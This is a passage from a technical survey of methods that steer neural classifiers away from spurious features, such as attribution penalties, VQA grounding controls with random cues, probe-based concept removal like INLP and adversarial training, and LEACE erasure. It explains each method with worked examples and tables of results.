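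VGG-16 still relied on the strings to some extent, as its error rose from 0.40 to 0.59 with random strings. Its error of 0.40 was also suspiciously lower than the 0.49 of the network trained without strings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the strings on the knee images with a vertical stripe, the error of DenseNet-121 rose from 0.53 to 0.85. One possible reason is that the penalty in practice covers only the string's own area and a narrow margin, in selected layers. The theorem requires switching off every unit that the string can influence, and in deep layers those units cover much of the image. Penalising a wider area would also suppress parts of the image that matter for the diagnosis.

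The penalty also requires someone to mark the spurious signal. Zhang and colleagues tried to automate this with a second network trained on a small set of clean images, and they penalised attribution to the areas that this network gave little importance. This worked on the chest X-rays even when the clean set was only 1% the size of the training data. It was much less reliable on the knees, where VGG-16 went back to using the strings.

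### Does guidance carry over to other attribution methods?

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post offensive or hateful. Their penalty applied to the attention weights of a single head, one of several sets of weights that each layer computes in parallel.

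On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the guided network's attention and the words the annotators chose was 0.54, compared with 0.13 for ordinary BERT. If the guided network relied more on the words its attention highlighted, removing them should lower its confidence more than it does for ordinary BERT. Confidence fell by 0.42 for the guided network and 0.45 for ordinary BERT, so the highlighted words seem to have mattered no more to the guided network's predictions.

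This comparison is limited because the figures for ordinary BERT come from a 2021 paper by Mathew and colleagues, the difference in the drop is small, and the two networks highlight different words. The guided network also did better on a second measure, as its confidence fell less when it was given only the highlighted words. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses both the rationale and the wider context.

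They also report that guidance worked about equally well for any head in layers 6 to 11, with little change in classification, and take this as a sign of robustness. One would also expect this result if a single head can match almost any target while the rest of the network computes the prediction much as before.

Mathew and colleagues made a more direct comparison by guiding a recurrent network's attention towards the annotators' words and examining the network with LIME as well. LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output, so it does not depend on attention. With guidance, the token F1 of the attention weights, which measures how well the highlighted words match the annotators' words, rose from 0.37 to 0.51. LIME's token F1 rose only from 0.39 to 0.41, so about 15% of the improvement carried over to the method that the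 penalty did not use.

Attention remains a common target. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements Eilertsen and colleagues' method and an earlier one, again using attention weights as a practical stand-in for the model's explanation. Work on images has started to use other targets. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) guides training with regions identified by measuring changes in the network's output, because maps based on gradients or activations describe the network less faithfully. A penalty based on these measurements is closer to a test of what the network relies on, as are penalties that change the input directly.

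Choosing an attribution method for the check is also difficult. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared ten methods on 1,000 images across several types of network, from convolutional networks to recent transformers. The ranking of the methods changed with the type of network, so a method that works well on one network may be a poor check on another. To test a method, a developer can plant a spurious word in the training data, measure how much the classifier relies on it by swapping the word, and see whether the method's scores rise and fall with that reliance.

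## Does higher accuracy show that the penalty worked?

A rise in test accuracy after a developer adds a penalty does not show that the penalty worked as intended. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, guided networks did better on reviews from other sources although their reliance on the rationale words had hardly changed. A penalty affects training in many ways, and some of them raise accuracy on a particular test regardless of which features the developer meant to influence.

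Researchers have examined this problem most closely in visual question answering (VQA). A VQA network is a classifier that receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "Is this food sweet?", and picks an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. In VQA v2, a standard dataset, "yes" is the correct answer to most questions that begin "Is there a". The target concept is the answer that the photograph supports, and the opening words of the question are a spurious feature.

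### A test that reverses the usual answers

In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged this collection into VQA-CPv2 so that the usual answers differ between training and test. They grouped the questions by opening words and answer, and assigned whole groups to training or test. Among yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. UpDn, a common VQA network, reaches 84.0% accuracy on the training questions and 40.1% on the test questions.

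A small calculation shows how a penalty can raise accuracy on such a test without improving how the network reads images. Suppose that for one type of question "no" is correct 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test. The network adds up two kinds of evidence:

log-odds of "yes" = w · log(0.2/0.8) + s

The first term is the habit learned from the question, with weight w. The second term, s, is the evidence from the image. It is 1 if the image favours "yes" and −1 if it favours "no", and evidence of this strength is right about 73% of the time. With w = 1, the first term is −1.39, which outweighs the image, so the network always answers "no". Its accuracy is 80% in training and 20% in the test. If a penalty halves w, the first term is only −0.69, so the network follows the image and its accuracy is about 73% in both training and the test. Test accuracy rises by 53 points, although s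 has not changed. Any penalty that weakens w this much would have the same effect, even one that has nothing to do with images.

### Human cues and random cues

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) and SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), both from 2019, train a VQA network to base its answers on the parts of the image that people consider relevant. An object detector first divides the image into regions, each described by a list of numbers. Both methods measure the sensitivity of answer a to region v by the input gradient, summed over those numbers:

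S(a, v) = Σⱼ ∂P(a)/∂vⱼ

HINT penalises the network when this measure ranks the regions differently from how people rank them. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. SCR also penalises it when the most influential region affects a wrong answer more than the correct one. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight to ten points.

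Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human cues had caused this improvement. They repeated the training with random cues and with irrelevant cues, which reversed the human importance scores. They also tried a penalty that uses no cues and pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Open questions" excludes yes/no and counting questions, and the last column comes from networks trained and tested on the original VQA v2, where the usual answers do not change.

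| Training | Training questions | Shifted test | Yes/no questions, shifted test | Open questions, shifted test | Unshifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
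| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

Random cues worked as well as human ones on the shifted test, even when Shrestha and colleagues drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The penalty without cues did about as well. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where the usual answer is reversed. Accuracy fell on the training questions and on unshifted data. This is the pattern in the calculation above. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalties worked by weakening the habit learned from the questions.

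The human cues may still have had a small effect. On open questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, a difference that the overall figures hide because random cues did better on yes/no questions. But the penalty without cues scored 47.8% on open questions, so human cues gave almost no advantage.

It is also unclear why the penalty without cues worked. If an answer is correct in a share q of similar cases, the score that minimises the combined loss is q/(1 + λ). A network that fitted this loss perfectly would therefore shrink all its scores by the same factor and give the same answers as before. The improvement probably comes from how fine-tuning disturbs the network before it reaches that point.

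Shrestha and colleagues also examined which regions the correct answers depended on. They counted an answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's qualified, although the versions with irrelevant or random cues did worse. These percentages are rough because the measure uses the input gradient, which can miss regions a model relies on.

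### How far guessing can go

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) showed that a program can score well on parts of the shifted test without using the image. The program counted how often each answer followed each question opening in the training data, then picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare for that opening. It got 83% of the yes/no questions and 49% of the counting questions right, better than any published method in the comparison, but only 0.02% of the open questions. Taking an ordinary trained network's second-ranked answer instead of its first raised its accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%.

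Developers had often chosen penalty strengths by accuracy on this same test set, which favours settings that reverse the habit learned in training. Teney and colleagues tested a penalty that pairs each question with the wrong image and lowers the score of the correct answer. At the penalty strength with the best overall test result, the network's accuracy on the shifted test rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but its accuracy on held-out questions with the same usual answers as the training data fell from 64.7% to 54.2%.

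The standard check for such damage was to train a second network on VQA v2 and test it there. Accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 57.2%, because "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2 and the penalty has little bias toward either answer to reverse. Shrestha and colleagues' figures for unshifted data also come from separately trained networks, so the fall from 64.4% to 61.3% may understate how much HINT and SCR reduce accuracy on familiar questions.

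The choice of training examples could also explain some of the improvement. People had marked the relevant regions for only some of the questions, and Teney and colleagues note that the answers to these questions resemble those in the shifted test more than the other training answers do. Fine-tuning on these questions could therefore help whatever the cues are. This could explain part of the success of random cues, but not the whole improvement, because the penalty without cues worked on random samples of questions.

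### When human cues do make a difference

The method in *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) passes the random-cue test. It combines two penalties on attributions with two kinds of training on edited images. In one, the network must give the correct answer after the developer blanks out the unimportant regions, and in the other it must be uncertain when only those regions remain. On computer-generated scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly, ordinary training reached 36.8% accuracy on a shifted test, VisFIS reached 43.8%, and VisFIS with random cues reached 33.3%.

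Human cues raised accuracy by about 4.7 points over the best method without them, which blanked out different random regions each time and reached 39.1%. The 10.5-point gap between human and random cues is too high an estimate of the benefit, because random cues did harm by making the network train on images that often lacked the evidence for the answer. HINT and SCR, in the versions that Ying and colleagues tested, did no better than the best method without human cues.

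They also gave random cues to one part of VisFIS at a time. Accuracy on the shifted test fell to 36.7% when the training on images without the unimportant regions used random cues, and to 39.6% when the penalty that aligns attributions with the human scores used them. Accuracy was 44.2%, slightly higher than with correct cues, when the penalty on attributions to unimportant regions used them. That penalty is the part most like the one Liu and Avci used on identity terms, and here its benefit did not depend on penalising the right regions.

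Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier experiments tested guidance under unfair conditions. In the data they used, GQA, a large set of questions generated from detailed descriptions of photographs, the object detector correctly identified everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions and 26% of the shifted test questions. If a question is about a cow and the detector labelled the cow as something else, directing the network to that region teaches it nothing useful. Earlier methods also matched human marks to regions by location alone. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

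They corrected the missing and mislabelled objects in the training data and required cues to match in content. They then tested the networks on ordinary detector output, and also reported separate results for questions where the detector had found everything relevant. The table gives accuracy on those questions in the shifted test. AttAlign is a penalty on attention weights. The last column gives the share of questions on which the network relied on the relevant objects, according to a separate measure, after training with corrected data and content-matched cues.

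| Guidance | Original data and cues | Corrected data, cues matched by location | Corrected data, cues matched by content | Relied on relevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 17.4% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 18.6% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 18.1% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 21.1% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 22.3% |

With corrected data, all four methods outperformed training without guidance. None lowered accuracy on the full unshifted test by more than half a point, and this time the same trained networks were tested on both sets. So weakening a habit does not fully explain these improvements, though it seems to explain HINT's and SCR's on VQA-CPv2.

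AttAlign succeeded, whereas guided attention in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment left the rest of the network almost unchanged. This is probably because UpDn has only one set of attention weights over the image regions. No lower layer can copy information between regions beforehand, so a change in attention is harder to bypass.

Much of the original criticism still holds, however. Correcting the data improved accuracy by 6.6 points without any guidance, whereas HINT and SCR then added only 1.6 and 1.8 points and barely changed how often the network relied on relevant objects. Reich and Schultz report no results with random cues, so even these small improvements could partly have another cause. The evidence is stronger for AttAlign and VisFIS, which, with the penalty unchanged, gained more than two points when the cues matched in content instead of only in location.

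The results were less consistent with another network and another set of questions. With LXMERT, a larger network, VisFIS raised accuracy on the same kind of questions from 69.9% to 72.7% with content-matched cues but lowered it to 68.5% with location-matched ones. HINT lowered it to 67.7%, and SCR left it almost unchanged. On a smaller set of everyday questions written by people, the corrections did not consistently help. Reich and Schultz say that the object descriptions for those images are too sparse to support firm conclusions.

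Their reply therefore shows that guidance can help when the cues are accurate, but not that HINT and SCR improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by making the network focus on the right regions, since random cues worked equally well on that dataset.

### Better accuracy without better attributions

An expert can outline the part of an X-ray that matters for the diagnosis. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether methods that use such outlines improve accuracy and attributions together. They first used artificial images in which a small box in one corner revealed the class, and on these images accuracy and attributions did improve together.

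On real X-rays they often did not. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the images with pneumonia came from one view, and in the test 90% came from the other. The table gives AUC on this test, where 0.5 is chance. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the most important parts of the image, according to two attribution methods, match the area marked by experts. The last column gives AUC for networks trained and tested on images in which view and disease were unrelated. All figures are averages over ten runs.

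| Training | AUC, shifted test | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, occlusion | AUC, view unrelated to disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Surroundings scrambled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

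ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal representation of the full X-ray and of the same X-ray with the pixels outside the marked area scrambled. It had the highest AUC on the shifted test, although its attributions matched the marked area slightly less well than the ordinary network's. The adversarial method has the same aim but trains a second network to tell the two representations apart. GradMask penalises input gradients outside the marked area. Its input gradients overlapped best with the marked area, but it only reached chance level on the shifted test. A developer choosing by attribution maps would therefore have picked GradMask. The shifted test alone would have favoured ActDiff, but it would not have shown that ActDiff hurts performance when view and disease are unrelated.

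Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of the errors may not be confined to one part of the image. The direction of the X-ray changes how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a network can detect that direction from inside the marked area. It can also learn a pattern there and respond to it elsewhere.

In a second experiment, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the spurious feature was the X-ray's source collection. AUC on the shifted test rose from 0.70 to 0.74 with GradMask and to 0.73 with ActDiff, and overlap improved substantially with both. Scrambling the edges of the training images gave the highest AUC, 0.77, without improving the overlap. The relation between accuracy and attributions thus varied with the method and the data. The training sets were small (2,696 and 5,542 images), and the artificial shifts were large. The validation images used to choose settings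 also had the reversed correlation, so they provided information that a developer would not normally have.

### What each control rules out

Developers can test whether the content of the human marks matters by replacing them with random ones. If random marks improve accuracy as much as human ones, the content of the human marks did not cause the improvement. For a comment filter, the developer could penalise a random list of words that appear as often as the identity terms. The random and human versions should use the same training examples, since the annotated ones may be unusual. Comparing the random version with a third network, trained without marks, shows whether the random marks reduce accuracy.

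*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses a subtler control that pairs real human annotations with the wrong images. It fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers, on records of where people looked. The network's attention matched human gaze better on all five measures than that of a control network trained on shuffled records. Shuffling preserves general habits, such as any tendency to look at the middle of a picture, so these habits can't explain the difference. But the training directly targeted the match with human gaze, and Viviano and colleagues' results show that such a match can improve without better classification.

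A developer can check whether a penalty has merely reversed a habit by testing the same trained network on both shifted and unshifted data. A successful penalty may still lower accuracy on unshifted data, because the spurious feature helps there. In the calculation above, the network that followed the image lost seven points on familiar questions but was still better for a user who wanted answers based on the image. Shrestha and colleagues are therefore too strict in expecting a properly grounded network to improve on both training and test questions.

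Training accuracy is weaker evidence by itself, because it falls both when a penalty interferes with learning in general and when the network stops using a spurious feature. It is more useful for matching penalties of similar severity. SCR with human cues reached 75.9% on the training questions, and the penalty without cues, when applied to all the data, reached 75.7%. Their accuracies on the shifted test were 49.1% and 48.2%. With training accuracy nearly equal, the human cues therefore improved test accuracy by at most about one point.

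Changing only the image or the listed word directly tests whether a classifier relies on it. Teney and colleagues recommend test sets with pairs of examples that differ only in this way, including pairs in which the correct answer changes. Dixon and colleagues' templates had no pairs in which the answer changes. Such a test can expose a network that satisfies an attribution penalty but still uses the penalised feature, as one did with the letters on the knee X-rays.

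## What goes wrong when a probe stands in for the concept?

A developer can replace "gay" with "straight" in a comment to see whether the score changes, but can't do the same for the author's gender, race or age. These show through many weak hints, such as spelling, grammar and topic, most of which a word list would miss. A network can still pick them up. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent network to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. Their 166,000 training tweets carried race labels, which an earlier statistical model had inferred from the author's location and choice of words. Race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, but a probe could still predict race from the network's internal representation with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

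Developers who try to remove a property from a classifier's representation use a probe both to locate the property and to check that it is gone. The probe is therefore a proxy for the property. When used to locate the property, it can point to features that the classifier needs for its main task. When used to check the removal, it can miss what remains of the property.

### Removing a property by projection

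Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which works on a network that has already been through training:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation z. The probe's score is w·z, where w is a list of weights scaled to length 1.
2. Remove the part of each representation that lies along w: z′ = z − (w·z)w. The probe now gives every text a score of 0.
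3. Train a new probe on the projected representations, and repeat until no new probe does better than guessing.
4. Retrain the network's final layer on the projected representations.

INLP repeats its projection step because a property usually affects many directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on embeddings of the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 projections, a linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They had expected this, since INLP only protects against linear probes.

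### Why a probe can use main-task features

INLP assumes that w points to the property and nothing else. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show that this can be false even under conditions that favour the probe. They assume that the representation consists of two separate sets of numbers, one for the main task and one for the property, and that a linear rule can predict the property perfectly from its own set. The layers that compute the representation stay fixed. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With enough training, logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data.

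They further assume that the main-task numbers also predict the property among the examples nearest to the boundary of a clean probe, which uses only the property's own numbers. By their lemma, the maximum-margin probe will then give the main-task numbers some weight, although doing so cannot improve its accuracy.

A two-number representation shows why a probe trained to predict gender can also use profession. The first number is profession, positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is gender, positive for men and negative for women. Suppose the training texts nearest the boundary describe a male surgeon at (0.577, 1) and a female nurse at (−0.577, −1). All other texts have gender values beyond ±2 and profession values between −1 and 1. A probe that uses only gender classifies every text correctly with a margin of 1. A probe with w = (0.5, 0.866) also classifies every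 text correctly, and its margin is 0.5 · 0.577 + 0.866 · 1 ≈ 1.15. Maximum-margin training therefore selects the second probe, which uses profession as well as gender.

### A fair classifier after one projection

Suppose a classifier decides between surgeon and nurse by the sign of the first number and ignores gender. The table shows how projecting along w = (0.5, 0.866) changes three new texts about surgeons.

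| Before projection (profession, gender) | w·z | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.366 | (0.317, −0.183) |
| (1, −1) | −0.366 | (1.183, −0.683) |
| (1, 3) | 3.098 | (−0.549, 0.317) |

All three texts had a profession value of 1 before the projection. The projection changes the first number to 0.75 · profession − 0.433 · gender, which gives 0.317 for the man at (1, 1) and 1.183 for the woman at (1, −1). The man at (1, 3) gets a negative value, so the classifier labels him a nurse. The classifier's rule is unchanged, but its output now depends on gender.

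Retraining the final layer cannot fix this, because after the projection both numbers are multiples of 0.866 · profession − 0.5 · gender, and no classifier can separate profession from gender in that mixture. If a second probe finds any trace of gender there, the second projection moves every text to (0, 0), which removes the profession information too.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, the first projection damages the main-task features, and later projections cannot undo the damage. If the probe relies only on main-task features, the projection leaves the property untouched. Each further projection shortens the representations if the new probe finds a direction that earlier probes did not cover and the texts still vary along it. After enough steps, INLP can destroy all the information in the representation.

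Using fewer projections limits the damage. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' means, protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) keeps the repeated steps but replaces the linear probe with a neural network, so that the representation does not lose a dimension at each step. However, Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways.

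Ravfogel and colleagues also describe training each probe on texts from one randomly chosen main-task class, such as surgeons, which should reduce the tilt. Every text then has the same profession label, so the label cannot help to predict gender. They introduced this for another reason, to stop probes from recovering gender within a single profession.

### What happened to clean classifiers

Real networks do not satisfy all of these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on four datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three real datasets and used sums of word embeddings for the synthetic one.

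| Dataset | Main task | Property to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |

They varied κ, the share of examples in which the main-task label and the property label agree. A value of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means each label fully determines the other. They started from clean classifiers, trained on examples with only one value of the property so the property could not help predict the main-task label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

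With INLP, main-task accuracy on the synthetic data eventually fell to chance (50%) at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every κ except 0.5. On both Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% when the labels were correlated.

Stopping early avoids this collapse but not the mixing of features. On the synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues tested reliance directly by changing a sentence's length and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any removal. A developer who stopped when accuracy began to drop would have made a clean classifier rely on sentence length.

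These tests kept the final layer frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it, which lets the classifier adapt to the changed axes. The frozen tests therefore probably overstate the loss in practice. The results are more damaging for amnesic probing, which removes a property with INLP and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the network was using it. This method would wrongly indicate that all the clean classifiers used a property they ignored.

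### Training against a probe

Adversarial removal takes place while the network is learning. A probe called the adversary predicts the property from the representation, and training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss, L_probe. At the same time, training adjusts the rest of the network to lower

L = L_classification − λ · L_probe

In practice, a gradient reversal layer sits between the representation and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns to predict the property, while the layers below the reversal layer change in the direction that makes its predictions worse.

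Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training appeared to succeed completely, with the adversaries' accuracy at around 50% on every task. They then froze each network and trained a new probe on its representations. In the sentiment network, the new probe reached 56.0% accuracy, compared with the adversary's 49.0%, although it had the same architecture and used the same tweets. The table gives the accuracy of new probes and of the main task, in per cent.

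| Main task and property | Property, ordinary training | Property, with adversary | Main task, ordinary training | Main task, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention of a user, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention of a user, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention of a user, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

For gender, the new probe's advantage over guessing fell only from 10.1 to 8.5 points, so the adversary's result was almost entirely misleading. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because when Elazar and Goldberg trained new probes on 90% of the networks' own training tweets and tested them on the rest, the probes still reached 58% to 64% accuracy.

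One possible reason is that the adversary's loss rises when its predictions are wrong, even if the information is still there. Suppose the representation is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary predicts gender from the sign. If training swaps the two values, the adversary's accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, but a new probe would still be perfect. The adversary then adapts, the values swap again, and its average accuracy can stay near 50%. Elazar and Goldberg did see their adversaries' accuracy fluctuate around chance, but they did not establish why the information survived. They did find that the tweets that probes classified reliably contained rarer words, on which the network had been trained less.

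Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%. At λ = 5, the network no longer learned sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg also trained on data in which race was correlated with sentiment. A new probe then predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. When the adversary had a larger hidden layer, the probe's accuracy was between 64% and 69%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

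Kumar and colleagues point out that a representation can contain a property the classifier doesn't use, so a successful new probe does not prove reliance. More seriously, their theorem shows that a network can rely on the property even when the best probe does no better than it would on a clean representation.

Suppose a network must reduce each text to a single number, and four texts have (profession, gender) values of (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). If the network keeps only profession, the numbers are 1, −1, 3 and −3. If it computes 0.8 · profession + 0.6 · gender, they are 1.4, −1.4, 1.8 and −1.8. Both versions put the texts in the same order, so a threshold probe predicts gender equally well from either. Both also separate the professions perfectly, but including gender raises the smallest distance from zero from 1 to 1.4, so maximum-margin training on the main task selects that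 version. A new surgeon at (1, 1) then scores 1.4, while one at (1, −1) scores only 0.2.

By the theorem, such an alternative always exists under assumptions like those of the lemma. With additional assumptions about the examples nearest to the boundary, it also has the lower combined loss, L, so training against the adversary leads to the wrong choice.

### Measuring reliance without removing the property

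Kumar and colleagues needed a measure of reliance that does not use a probe, because gender cannot be edited out of a tweet. They use the minority group, the examples in which the usual pairing of labels fails. On MultiNLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. If Acc is a classifier's accuracy on this group and Acc* is that of a clean classifier, the spuriousness score is

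ψ = |1 − Acc / Acc*|

If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority group right and another gets 60%, the second scores 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct test of changing the sentence length. The score has two weaknesses. It requires labels for the property, and the absolute value gives a positive score to a classifier that does unusually well on the minority group, perhaps because that classifier has learned to reverse the correlation.

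On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the two Twitter datasets. On the synthetic data, adversarial training produced a positive score, whereas ordinary training produced a score of zero. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a clean MultiNLI classifier, its score rose from the seventh iteration onwards.

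The MultiNLI probes also show why 50% accuracy is the wrong target when labels are correlated. After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy was close to κ. A representation with only main-task information would allow the same accuracy, because knowing whether a sentence is a contradiction helps predict whether it contains a negation word. Lowering the accuracy further would require removing main-task information.

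### A guarantee against every linear probe

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) avoid training a probe. They prove that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same mean representation. For a linear probe, the average loss within a group is at least as high as the loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, always guessing the probe's output at that shared mean therefore does at least as well as the probe. An equivalent condition is that every number in the representation has zero covariance with the property.

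Many linear transformations achieve this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the part of z responsible for the covariance.

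For a property with two values, LEACE removes one direction, while INLP may remove dozens. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. They also removed this information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features. Both methods guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the removed information, so much of the additional loss came from changes that weren't needed to meet that guarantee.

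The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the formula, and it doesn't cover nonlinear probes. It also applies only to each group as a whole. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In that setting, the mean representations of all women and all men can be equal while those of female and male surgeons differ. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the new representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap widened again to 0.158.

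### Why LEACE still removes main-task information

The two-number representation shows the cost. Let profession and gender each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of r, and let the gender value be the label itself, +1 or −1. LEACE then sets the gender number to zero and changes the profession number to

profession − r · gender

If r is 0, profession is unaffected. If r is 0.6, a male surgeon with a profession value of 1 ends up at 0.4 and a female surgeon with the same value ends up at 1.6. A classifier that ignored gender now depends on it, as it did after the projection with a tilted probe. Here the cause is LEACE's guarantee that men and women will have the same average values. Men in this example are more often surgeons, so their average profession value is higher, and LEACE can only equalise the averages by lowering every man's value and raising every woman's. The profession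 value keeps only 1 − r² = 64% of its variance, and retraining cannot restore what is lost, as with correlated input features.

This may be what a developer wants if the aim is to give both groups the same average score, but it is a poor result if the aim is to judge two equally qualified people alike. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two aims conflict. If the main-task label and the property are associated, and a representation has the linear guarantee, then no linear score from it can both distinguish the main-task classes on average and have the same average for both groups within each class.

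Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) offer a partial remedy called SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It satisfies the same guarantee and also keeps the covariance between the representation and the main-task label unchanged. But they prove that once a developer retrains a linear final layer without a penalty on large weights, methods that remove the same directions produce the same predictions, whatever else they preserve.

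SPLICE can help when the final layer stays frozen or its retraining includes such a penalty. Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama models on sentences about people with various professions. Words such as "waitress" contain factual information about gender, whereas "plumber" carries only a stereotype. In Llama 3 8B, each one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88 and SPLICE to 0.82. The factor for factual gender, which should have stayed at 19.02, fell to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual gender factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so the model's use of the information can change even when the covariance is preserved.

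### How much is lost in practice

He and colleagues measured the loss on 19,237 chest X-rays. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. The table gives AUC for representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE, their own variant, equalises the group means separately for images with and without a collapsed lung.

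| | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier, all images | .907 | .731 | .865 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube compared with neither | .949 | .614 | .887 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube compared with neither | .886 | .808 | .854 |
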